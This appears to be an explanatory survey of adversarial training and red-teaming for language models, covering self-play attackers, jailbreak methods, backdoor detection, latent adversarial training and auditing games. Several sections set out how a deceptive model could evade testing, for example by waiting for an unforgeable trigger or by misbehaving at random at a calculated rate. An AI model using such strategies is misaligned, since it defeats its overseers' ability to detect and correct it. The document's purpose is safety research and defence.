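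The experiments show that a trained model can fall far short of the theoretical guarantee. During training, the target's rate of avoiding harmful replies levelled off near 100%. But X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attacker, still succeeded in 80% of test cases against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Self-RedTeam, compared with 88% before training. The Self-RedTeam adversary wrote only single prompts, so it could not have found these multi-turn attacks however skilled it became.

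### Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that zero-sum rewards make the adversary's job too easy. Because the adversary gains from anything that lowers the target's score, it can win by making the target produce gibberish, which teaches the target little about safety. The paper's method, AdvGame, instead rewards the adversary for making the target confuse harmful and harmless requests, so that it complies with a harmful one or avoids answering a harmless one.

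AdvGame also uses separate models for the two roles. Paulus and colleagues reason that a model able to write harmful attacks would be unsafe as a target. A shared model may also refuse to write attacks because of its safety training. Liu and colleagues' safety proof depends on zero-sum rewards, so it does not apply to AdvGame.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* introduces a third method, AdvGRPO, which also uses separate models but trains them in alternation. It first trains the adversary alone, because a new target can learn to deflect weak attacks faster than a new adversary can learn to write strong ones. Without this stage, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 7.1% instead of 4.9%, averaged over three runs.

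Researchers have tried all three methods on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the table below, the HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN columns show the percentage of harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply, so lower is better. DAN is a collection of human-written jailbreaks. The XSTest column shows the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, so higher is better.

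| Training | Source of the figures | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| None | *Learning to Attack and Defend* | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter adversary | *Learning to Attack and Defend* | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
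| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter adversary | *Learning to Attack and Defend* | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

The two sources give different figures for the same untrained model, so rows from one are not directly comparable with rows from the other. For example, *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that AdvGRPO answered more of the harmless requests than AdvGame, but the untrained model also scored much higher in that paper's tests, and each method changed the score only slightly. The comparison between AdvGame and Self-RedTeam is more reliable because Paulus and colleagues tested both in the same way.

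AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam depends on the type of attack. With PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a readable prompt, the attack success rate on HarmBench requests was 7.2% against AdvGame's target and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam's. With GCG, which adds unreadable text, the rates were 25.3% and 23.4%. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately limited AdvGame's adversary to natural language. In some cases, AdvGame training also made the target less useful. One Llama model answered 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts before training and 69.9% after.

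Changing how the judge evaluated replies affected AdvGame's results more than leaving the adversary untrained. The judge normally compares two replies and picks the better one. When Paulus and colleagues had it score each reply separately, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. When they kept the comparisons but did not train the adversary, the rate rose only to 16.6%. A developer with a strong adversary may therefore still get poor results if the judge's scores are unreliable or easy to exploit.

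Comparing the two AdvGRPO rows tests more directly whether a more capable adversary produces a more robust target. Attacks from all three collections of harmful prompts succeeded less often against the target trained with the larger adversary, but the improvement on DAN was smaller than the usual variation between training runs. That target also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts (88.8% compared with 95.6%), so some of the added safety may come from refusing more often.

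The weak result on DAN may also reflect a lack of variety in the attacks. AdvGRPO's adversary settled on a narrow set of approaches, and two techniques for making its word choice less predictable did not fix this. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests rewarding new strategies or training against a varied group of targets, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

Self-play can also produce training material for a later stage. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, self-play reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 41.3% to 25.8%. They then used the adversaries from self-play to attack two other models, kept the runs in which those models finished their tasks safely, and trained the Qwen model to imitate those runs. The attack success rate fell to 0.22%, and the share of tasks completed safely under attack rose from 54.8% to 76.2%. The adversary in these tests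 could revise its attacks during a task, but its weights were fixed, so it could not learn from the improved target.

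## Failures that a stronger adversary still cannot trigger

OpenAI plans to use each more robust model to train a stronger adversary, but even a much stronger adversary may find only a few more failures. In Christiano's illustration, where the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find, 1,000 times as much computing adds only about ten failures, because $\log_2 1{,}000\approx 10$. Finding the 50th failure would take 36 million years with the original computing power and 36,000 years with 1,000 times as much.

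This result depends on the doubling. If the $N$th failure took $N^2$ seconds, the same increase in computing would take the adversary about 32 times as far down the list. Hughes and colleagues also fitted much less discouraging curves to repeated jailbreak attempts, but those curves describe failures that random changes to a request can trigger.

Failures that the adversary cannot trigger may still occur in deployment. Suppose 200 such failures remain and each occurs about once in a billion requests. A service that handles a million requests a day would fail about once every five days.

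### Triggers that are easy to check but hard to produce

An adversary may know what would make the target fail and still be unable to produce that input. In Christiano's example, the target misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. The target can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, but nobody has found the factors. An adversary that read this rule in the target's internals still couldn't trigger the failure without them. If someone later published the factors, the target would probably encounter them eventually.

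The same problem arises with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. Hubinger's 2019 essay, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gives two more examples: a future date and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The date is the weaker example because an adversary can write "2030" at the top of a letter. A date is hard to fake only if the target requires better evidence, such as a year of consistent news and prices.

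Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a rule about RSA-2048 by accident. But a deceptive target, which behaves well in training so that developers won't change it, needs a sign that testing is over and has reason to pick one that developers can't fake. The bookkeeping model might wait for a payment confirmation with a bank's digital signature. Anyone can check the signature with the bank's public key, but producing it takes the bank's private key. The developers could ask a bank to help only if they knew what the model was waiting for.

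Some failures don't depend on the input at all. If a deceptive target can't tell testing from real use, it can misbehave at random. Let $p$ be its chance of behaving well each time, $n$ the number of tests and $m$ the number of later uses. It succeeds if it passes every test and then misbehaves at least once, which has probability

$$p^n(1-p^m)$$

If the target behaves well on each input with probability $p$, and faces $n$ tests followed by $m$ uses, its best choice is $p^m=n/(n+m)$. A target that follows this strategy and passes every test will misbehave at least once in use with probability $m/(m+n)$. That is 50% if there are as many uses as tests, and about 1% if there are 100 tests per use. A more skilful adversary doesn't change these figures, because no input makes misbehaviour more likely. Only more tests reduce the risk, and few developers could run 100 tests for each customer use.

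### When a trigger becomes available

In 2019, nobody knew whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed, so an adversary couldn't show that an input containing one was possible. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, developed with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

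An adversary can now copy the proof into an input, so testing for this trigger no longer requires a mathematical discovery. But the proof became available to everyone at once, so if a company had released a target with this rule in October 2026, users could have set it off as soon as the company could test for it. The rule is of little use in a target trained on data that includes the proof, because the proof no longer indicates that testing is over. A deceptive target would need another sign that testing is over, and there are still many it could use.

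The first version of the proof ran to 17 million lines, probably too many for a language model to read in one input. A target whose trigger was a proof might therefore have responded to weaker evidence, such as a convincing report that Lean had accepted one. An adversary could have forged that report in 2019. A trigger is only as hard to produce as the easiest evidence the target will accept, so an adversary should try forgeries before concluding that it cannot produce one.

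The factors of RSA-2048 are still unknown. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports progress on smaller numbers from the same contest. RSA-896 has 896 binary digits, compared with 2,048 for RSA-2048. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, the standard method for factoring such numbers, RSA-2048 would take tens of billions of times as much computing as RSA-896. A better method could change that estimate. More capable AI lets an adversary produce some of these triggers, but a more capable target can also choose harder ones.

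### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano proposes a method called relaxed adversarial training, which makes the adversary's task easier. The adversary may give a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of writing out an input that makes the target fail. The judge then has to work out what the target would do on such an input without being able to run the target on it.

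Christiano sets two conditions on the descriptions that the adversary may use. It should still be easy enough for the target to behave acceptably on all of them. And if the target would behave unacceptably on any of them, the adversary should be able to find such a description easily.

These conditions can conflict, because allowing more descriptions helps the adversary but can make the target's task impossible. For example, even an honest bookkeeping model would fail on "a situation in which the bookkeeping model steals", because the description assumes the theft. Christiano would therefore allow descriptions of what an input contains but exclude those that assume the bad behaviour.

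Hubinger proposes a penalty that makes this exclusion less important. If the adversary offers the description $\alpha$, the penalty for the target $M$ is

$$L_M=P_M(\alpha\text{ arises in use})\times P_M(M\text{ is unacceptable}\mid\alpha\text{ arises})$$

An amplified version of $M$ estimates both probabilities. The table uses invented figures to apply this formula to the bookkeeping model, with one month of a company's records as the input.

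| Description | Chance it arises | Chance of theft if it does | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews payments below £500 | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 0.0003 |
| The records contain the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in 10 million | 90% | 0.00000009 |
| The records have an all-zero SHA-512 hash | 1 in $10^{154}$ | 100% | Practically zero |
| The model steals | 3 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.0003 |

A SHA-512 hash is a 512-digit binary fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. Some text almost certainly has a fingerprint of all zeros, but nobody can find one. Developers can ignore a failure that only such a text triggers, because users will practically never produce one either. The RSA trigger is more serious than its small penalty suggests, because the model would steal about nine times on average if it processed 100 million months of records.

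The last row shows why Hubinger can allow descriptions that assume bad behaviour. For an honest model, the chance that such a situation arises is close to zero, so the penalty is small. But the description doesn't indicate when the model steals, so the amplified system has to estimate the chance of theft itself. Hubinger acknowledges that this moves much of the difficulty from finding an input to estimating a probability.

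The penalty can also be too low. It measures the chance that the described situation arises and the target misbehaves in it, so it doesn't count failures in other situations. If a target had 1,000 equally likely triggers that never occurred together, describing one of them would capture only a thousandth of the risk. To capture the rest, the adversary would have to find a description that also covered the other triggers.

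### What relaxed adversarial training requires

The amplified system has to behave acceptably itself, which is the recursion problem. Hubinger also sets four conditions for its oversight of the target, where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable probability of failure:

1. If the amplified system estimates the target's probability of failure at less than $\epsilon$, the true probability is also less than $\epsilon$.
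2. If the true probability is greater than $\epsilon$, some description would convince the amplified system of this.
3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. Training can produce, without too much difficulty, a good target that the amplified system can confidently recognise as good.

The first condition requires accurate predictions about situations that nobody can create. The amplified system has no factors of RSA-2048 to show the target, so it can't check its estimate by experiment. Hubinger sees some reason for hope, because only conditions that the target knows about and can test will affect its behaviour. An amplified version of the target should know about those conditions too, which is another form of epistemic dominance.

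Hubinger expects the second and third conditions to be easier to meet, because the amplified system can be suspicious by default. If the adversary can't understand part of the target, it needs only a plausible account of how that part might cause a failure.

Suspicion makes the fourth condition harder to meet, since a good target must provide enough evidence to overcome it. If the amplified system assigns at least a 1% chance of failure to any target it can't understand, and $\epsilon$ is one in a million, every such target would fail the test, including the honest ones. Hubinger considers this condition the most critical, and concludes that the approach depends on tools for understanding the target's internals.

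Developers could inspect a network after training, reward it during training for being easy to understand, or choose a design that makes it so. Hubinger suggests trying to separate a target's knowledge of the world from its planning and its objective, so that an overseer could check the objective directly. A capable network might not separate cleanly into these parts.

Training against what the tools reveal is also risky. Christiano warns that after many rounds it might remove the failures that developers can understand and leave the ones they can't. Unless developers have great confidence in their tools, he thinks they should treat even one potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the failure away and continuing.

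Hubinger also considers using the target only when its own beliefs about training suggest that an input could have come from training. An input containing the factors of RSA-2048 would probably fail this check. Developers wouldn't have to produce the trigger in advance, but they would have to find and read those beliefs inside the target.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in Berkeley, have studied when it is possible to recognise a trigger as it arrives. They use backdoors as a simpler stand-in for deception. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on a secret trigger and almost normally otherwise. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, define a game between an attacker and a defender:

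1. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no to every input, and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share $\epsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and must say which.

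Even though the defender can read the whole function, it generally couldn't do better than guess if the attacker could choose the trigger. The attacker could pick two equally normal functions and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. Drawing the trigger at random prevents the attacker from doing this.

With unlimited computing, the defender's chance of winning depends on $\epsilon$ and on $d$, the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best strategy wins with probability

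$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\epsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta(d\epsilon)$ means a quantity proportional to $d\epsilon$, up to constant factors. If $d$ is 1,000 and the functions differ on one input in a million, their proof guarantees a win at least 98.5% of the time. If the functions may differ on one input in 1,000, no strategy can guarantee winning more than 50.05% of the time, barely better than guessing.

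The defender's winning strategy is to train new functions to imitate the suspect function. In the first example, the defender trains each one on the suspect function's answers to about 200,000 random inputs, which will usually include none of the inputs affected by the backdoor. The defender then takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input it received, and reports a trigger if the result differs from the suspect function's answer.

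This strategy can take far too long to run, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can detect backdoors in it. The reverse doesn't always hold, so detecting a backdoor can be easier than learning the function.

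Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, show how this can work. If the inputs are uniformly random, few of them follow any one long path. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a long path in either the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger is unlikely to have followed a long path in the original, so the defender can flag any input that takes an unusually long path. For a tree with 1,000 endpoints and 99% confidence, this means flagging any input whose path includes 17 or more different questions, provided the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 10 billion. The check takes about as long as running the tree once.

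Their most discouraging theorem concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations that can represent a very wide range of programs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input, the trigger, so that no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing. The original circuit uses a secret key to produce answers that look random. The altered circuit uses a version of the key that doesn't work for the trigger, and has the opposite of the original answer for that input written in. Obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does, hides the alteration.

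Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger can be harder still. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues, who used digital signatures to hide a backdoor in a model. Distinguishing the altered model from an ordinary one would be computationally infeasible, even with full access to its internals. So in the worst case, a practical adversary searching before release gets no help from that access.

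### How far the backdoor results apply to deception

ARC argues that a deceptive target would probably differ from an honest one on very few training inputs, because training would otherwise have removed the difference. A defender with unlimited computing power can win when the difference is this rare. But the winning strategy relies on the trigger being chosen at random, whereas a deceptive target's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. New models trained to imitate the target might also become deceptive for the same reasons.

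A defence that examines how the target reaches an answer, like the check on decision trees, might transfer better. It could look for the reasoning that leads the target to conclude it is no longer in training. But such checks are hard to extend beyond simple cases. For logical formulas, a check could look for combinations of signals that rarely occur on ordinary inputs, but it would miss the backdoor in a formula Thomas Read found, where every part receives every combination at least an eighth of the time.

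Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the exact cryptographic construction, but trained networks are already hard to understand, so ARC takes obfuscation seriously as a practical problem. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can watch the whole training process. In the circuit example, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily detect the trigger. Similarly, developers might be able to use training records to learn how a target's hidden rule formed.

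### Estimating rare failures without finding one

Hubinger's penalty requires estimates of very small probabilities, which random testing can't provide. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a reasonable number of samples will almost always show no failures, whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. The paper studies a simple version of the problem, in which the failure is a particular next token (the unit of text that a model processes, roughly a word).

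*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ by breaking a rare event into more common steps. If an event requires nine steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the full event has a one-in-a-billion chance. Estimating each step's probability takes far fewer samples than waiting for the full event.

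This works only if a score can show that some inputs are closer to failure than others. With a trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048, the score may not improve until the adversary finds the correct pair, because a target that checks the multiplication can treat every wrong pair the same way.

ARC hopes to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour from a network's weights, without needing an example of it, and then train the network to reduce that estimate. According to an overview by one ARC researcher, the method must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For a simple kind of network with random weights, ARC can already estimate the average output more efficiently than by sampling.

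Trained networks are harder because their weights are not random. ARC plans to record structure as training adds it, partly to get around obfuscation, and use the record to improve the estimates. The researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into better estimates. The plan may be a way to meet Hubinger's conditions, but developers can't use it yet.

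### Changing the target's internal state

Latent adversarial training is a more practical way to relax the adversary's task. The adversary changes the target's activations (the numbers that represent an input inside the network) instead of the input. A target that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 must have some internal state that represents having found them. An adversary might create that state without knowing the factors.

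Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, acknowledge Christiano's and Hubinger's posts on the idea. They divide the network into early layers $f_\theta$, which turn an input into activations, and later layers $g_\theta$, which turn the activations into an answer. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le c}L\left(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\right)$$

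This is the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training, except that the adversary adds its change $\delta_i$ to the activations. The constant $c$ limits the size of the change.

Christiano's two conditions help explain why choosing the limit $c$ is difficult. If it is too low, the adversary may be unable to create the state that causes the failure. If it is too high, the target has to behave well in states that no real input could produce, which may make it less useful. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose the limit, and their results also depended on which layer they changed.

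Researchers tested the method on models in which they had planted backdoors. They then trained the models on clean data, without the triggers, and compared three kinds of perturbation: adversarial changes to the input, adversarial changes to the activations, and random changes to the activations. For language models, the input perturbations changed the numbers that represent each word.

In image recognition, latent training gave the best combinations of ordinary accuracy and resistance to 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack. On a combined measure of the two, its improvement was 68% larger than ordinary adversarial training's. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a patch on the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features of a scene. On the injury classification task from Ziegler and colleagues, the gains over ordinary adversarial training were about 1%.

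In text generation, latent training removed the same planted backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another. In some configurations, all three methods strengthened a backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice this.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave the adversary a more specific goal, which was to push the target's activations towards a chosen harmful response rather than make its answer worse in any way it could. The target then learned to give a harmless response despite the changed activations.

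Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors, which made the models give harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret phrase. They trained the models without the phrases, using a separate collection of harmful text as a rough guide to what the models might say. They compared ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to prefer harmless responses, with the same training plus latent attacks. Higher scores below mean safer answers when the prompt contained the secret phrase.

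| Trigger | Before training | Preference training | With latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

Preference training alone strengthened the backdoor in the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata". Latent attacks greatly weakened the backdoors in all five models, but the triggers still had some effect. The ILoveAppleJuice model, for example, scored 3.9 without its trigger and 0.0 with it.

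These results show that training can weaken a hidden behaviour even when nobody can produce its trigger. The evidence is too limited to support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. The triggers were fixed phrases, the researchers knew roughly what the harmful responses would look like, and every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters. A target model that reasons about whether it can get away with misbehaving might represent its trigger in a less accessible way.

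The method also improved resistance to jailbreaks. On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, PAIR attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after ordinary refusal training. The model's score on MMLU fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand, for example by presenting a dangerous request as a question about school history.

In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge, then tested how easily the models could relearn it. Repeated training on two examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained to forget without latent attacks, and 59.9% in models trained with them. The latent attacks made the knowledge harder to recover but evidently left much of it in place. A target might likewise stop showing a malign failure in tests but keep the ability behind it.

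### Later versions and the need for a target behaviour

Researchers in 2026 have tried to reduce the computation latent adversarial training requires and to broaden its scope. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) replaces full updates to the target's weights with low-rank ones, which adjust far fewer numbers. This saves computation, but developers must still decide which failures the adversary should provoke.

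*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can make a model much less useful, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak tests showed a small loss on MMLU. The 2026 paper's method trains on general character traits instead of specific harms, and the paper reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples.

In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), an adversary changes the model's activations to make it agree with an undesirable statement from a personality questionnaire, and training teaches the model to keep disagreeing. This may help with failures that nobody listed in advance, provided they depend on the traits in the questionnaire. But a bookkeeping model could learn to disagree with statements that endorse dishonesty and still steal when it thought nobody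 would check.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies the narrow range of behaviours in the training attacks as a fundamental limitation of the method. It proposes an adversary that doesn't need a specified harmful response, and reports broader coverage without a loss of usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues had earlier tried an adversary without a target response. The resulting model did about as well against some attacks as it did with a targeted adversary, and much worse against others.

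## Behaviours the adversary was never told to look for

Someone usually has to tell an adversary what kind of failure to provoke, whether it changes the target's inputs or its activations. Suppose a developer tells an adversary to make the bookkeeping model leak customer data or help a user evade tax. The adversary could be excellent at both and still never invent a ledger with an unreviewed payment, which would give the model a chance to steal, because the developer never told it to look for theft.

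A test catches a failure only if the failure lies within the brief, the adversary finds an input that triggers it, and the judge recognises it. Let $b$ be the chance that the failure lies within the brief, $s$ the chance that the adversary then triggers it, and $j$ the chance that the judge then recognises it. The detection rate $D$ is their product:

$$D=b\times s\times j$$

The table uses invented figures to compare ways of improving a test.

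| Test | $b$ | $s$ | $j$ | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Perfect search | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Perfect search and perfect judge | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Wider brief | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

A more skilled adversary mainly raises $s$. In this example, even a perfect search adds only about five percentage points, while the wider brief adds 24. A wider brief also spreads the same budget over more behaviours, which can lower $s$, but here it is still better as long as $s$ stays above 0.6.

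The formula ignores failures that an adversary stumbles on while looking for something else, so it is slightly pessimistic.

### How a brief leaves failures out

Like the goal list, the other parts of a brief exclude some failures. Each row below gives a setting a developer might choose when testing the bookkeeping model and a failure the test would then probably miss.

| Part of the brief | Setting | Failure it leaves out |
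|---|---|---|
| Goals | Data leaks and help with tax evasion | Theft by the model itself |
| Permitted inputs | Typed messages from a user | Theft that depends on what the company's records contain |
| Reward | One point per successful attack | A rare theft that takes far more effort to trigger than a common data leak |
| Judge's rubric | The wording of the model's replies | A fraudulent payment that comes with a polite, accurate reply |
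| Conversation length | 30 turns | Theft that begins after months of routine work |

Some adversaries are trained without a list of goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* points out that most earlier work rewarded the adversary whenever a content-safety classifier flagged the target's reply. An adversary trained this way may learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can detect other harms. Safety datasets also contain few examples of newer risks, such as malware or stolen data, so the classifier may miss those failures.

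An adversary limited in the types of input it uses or the length of its conversations can miss behaviours that depend on context. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-Red less practice with images and long conversations. Two of the behaviours that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted in models for *AuditBench* develop gradually. One model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation continues, and another becomes increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. An adversary that sends only one message per conversation would have little chance of noticing either behaviour.

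### Resistance that does not carry over

A gap in the adversary's instructions would matter less if training against some attacks also protected the target against others. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) states the problem formally. Let $S$ be the set of inputs the adversary may use in training and $T$ the set an attacker may use later. The attacker is "unforeseen" if $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more. The worst case over $T$ is at least as bad as the worst case over $S$, and the definition does not limit how much worse it can be.

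Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that resisting one attack can require vulnerability to another. In their example, a classifier chooses between two labels using one strong clue and many weak ones. One attack changes every clue slightly, which overturns the weak clues but not the strong one, so the classifier has to rely on the strong clue to resist it. The other attack overturns the strong clue by changing it alone by a large amount, so the classifier has to rely on the weak clues instead. Averaged over the two attacks, no classifier can get its error rate below 50%, the rate it would get by always giving the same answer.

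Tramèr and Boneh found a milder conflict in real image classifiers. A model trained against small pixel changes correctly classified 71.0% of photographs altered that way. When the adversary could use either pixel changes or a slight rotation and shift on each photograph, accuracy fell to 8.7%. Training on both attacks raised it to 65.7%, but accuracy dropped to 56.0% against an adversary that blended the two attacks, a combination the training had not included.

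In one case, training hid a weakness instead of removing it. A handwritten-digit classifier trained against three kinds of pixel change learned to give attacks no useful gradient to follow. It appeared robust to gradient-based attacks, but attacks that don't need a gradient cut its accuracy to 52%. An adversary can therefore miss failures because of its search method as well as its goals.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested defences for image classifiers with four new attacks and found that the defences gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

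In language models, how well robustness from adversarial training transfers to a new attack depends on how similar that attack is to the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained text classifiers against adversarial strings at the end of a text. The classifiers remained vulnerable to strings at the start, but the training protected them against BEAST, a weaker method of choosing strings for the end. When the string appeared 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their resistance and smaller ones kept less.

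Recent methods for training chatbots have a similar problem. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attacked models with prompts from a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave the diffusion model a harmful reply and had it fill in a prompt that would naturally lead to that reply, a technique called inpainting. The table shows the share of 100 harmful behaviours that each attack elicited from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. GCG adds unreadable text, PAIR rewrites a readable prompt, and Best-of-N makes random changes.

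| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Changes to the numbers representing words | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT, which combines two kinds of attack | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainted prompts alone | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
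| Inpainted prompts with changes to the word numbers | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N each succeeded against the latent-trained model at most 15% of the time, while inpainting succeeded 94% of the time, so a developer who tested with only the first three would have underestimated how vulnerable the model was. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods search thoroughly around a small set of prompts but cover too few of the ways people might phrase a request. A model may resist an elaborate attack but comply with the same request written in the past tense.

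Their own method, shown in the last row, trains on inpainted prompts, so its resistance to inpainting does not show that it would resist an unfamiliar attack. It also reduced the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, from 66.0% to 46.4%. However, increasing the number of different inpainted prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%.

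A similar limit applies to training against a list of failures. Anthropic (2026) studied AI agents working as alignment researchers and reports methods that reduced ten chosen failures. It cautions that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment because the study measured only those ten.

### Auditing games

Nobody can measure $b$ for a real model without a complete list of its failures, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the model had a hidden objective related to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developers intended. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the objective.

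An AI investigator can play such a game repeatedly, whereas people can play only once because afterwards they know the answer. The investigator in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reached its 42% success rate only when many copies ran in parallel and the researchers' software combined their findings. A single copy succeeded in 13% of runs and often fixated on an early hypothesis. The investigators relied on tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data, which an outside tester would rarely have. The researchers also used this game to develop the investigator, so it may do worse on unfamiliar models.

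Another agent in the same project received a description of a behaviour and built a test for it. Its tests correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The two agents had different tasks and targets, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is consistent with an unknown failure being much harder to find than one described in advance.

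One game gives little evidence about other flaws, so AuditBench covers 14 behaviours with 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The weaker method rewarded evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

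The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens before making ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Has the target continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
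| User sampling with a helper model | Has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Writes the start of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the target's activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many different prompts for the investigators to try. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigators used them badly. They never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

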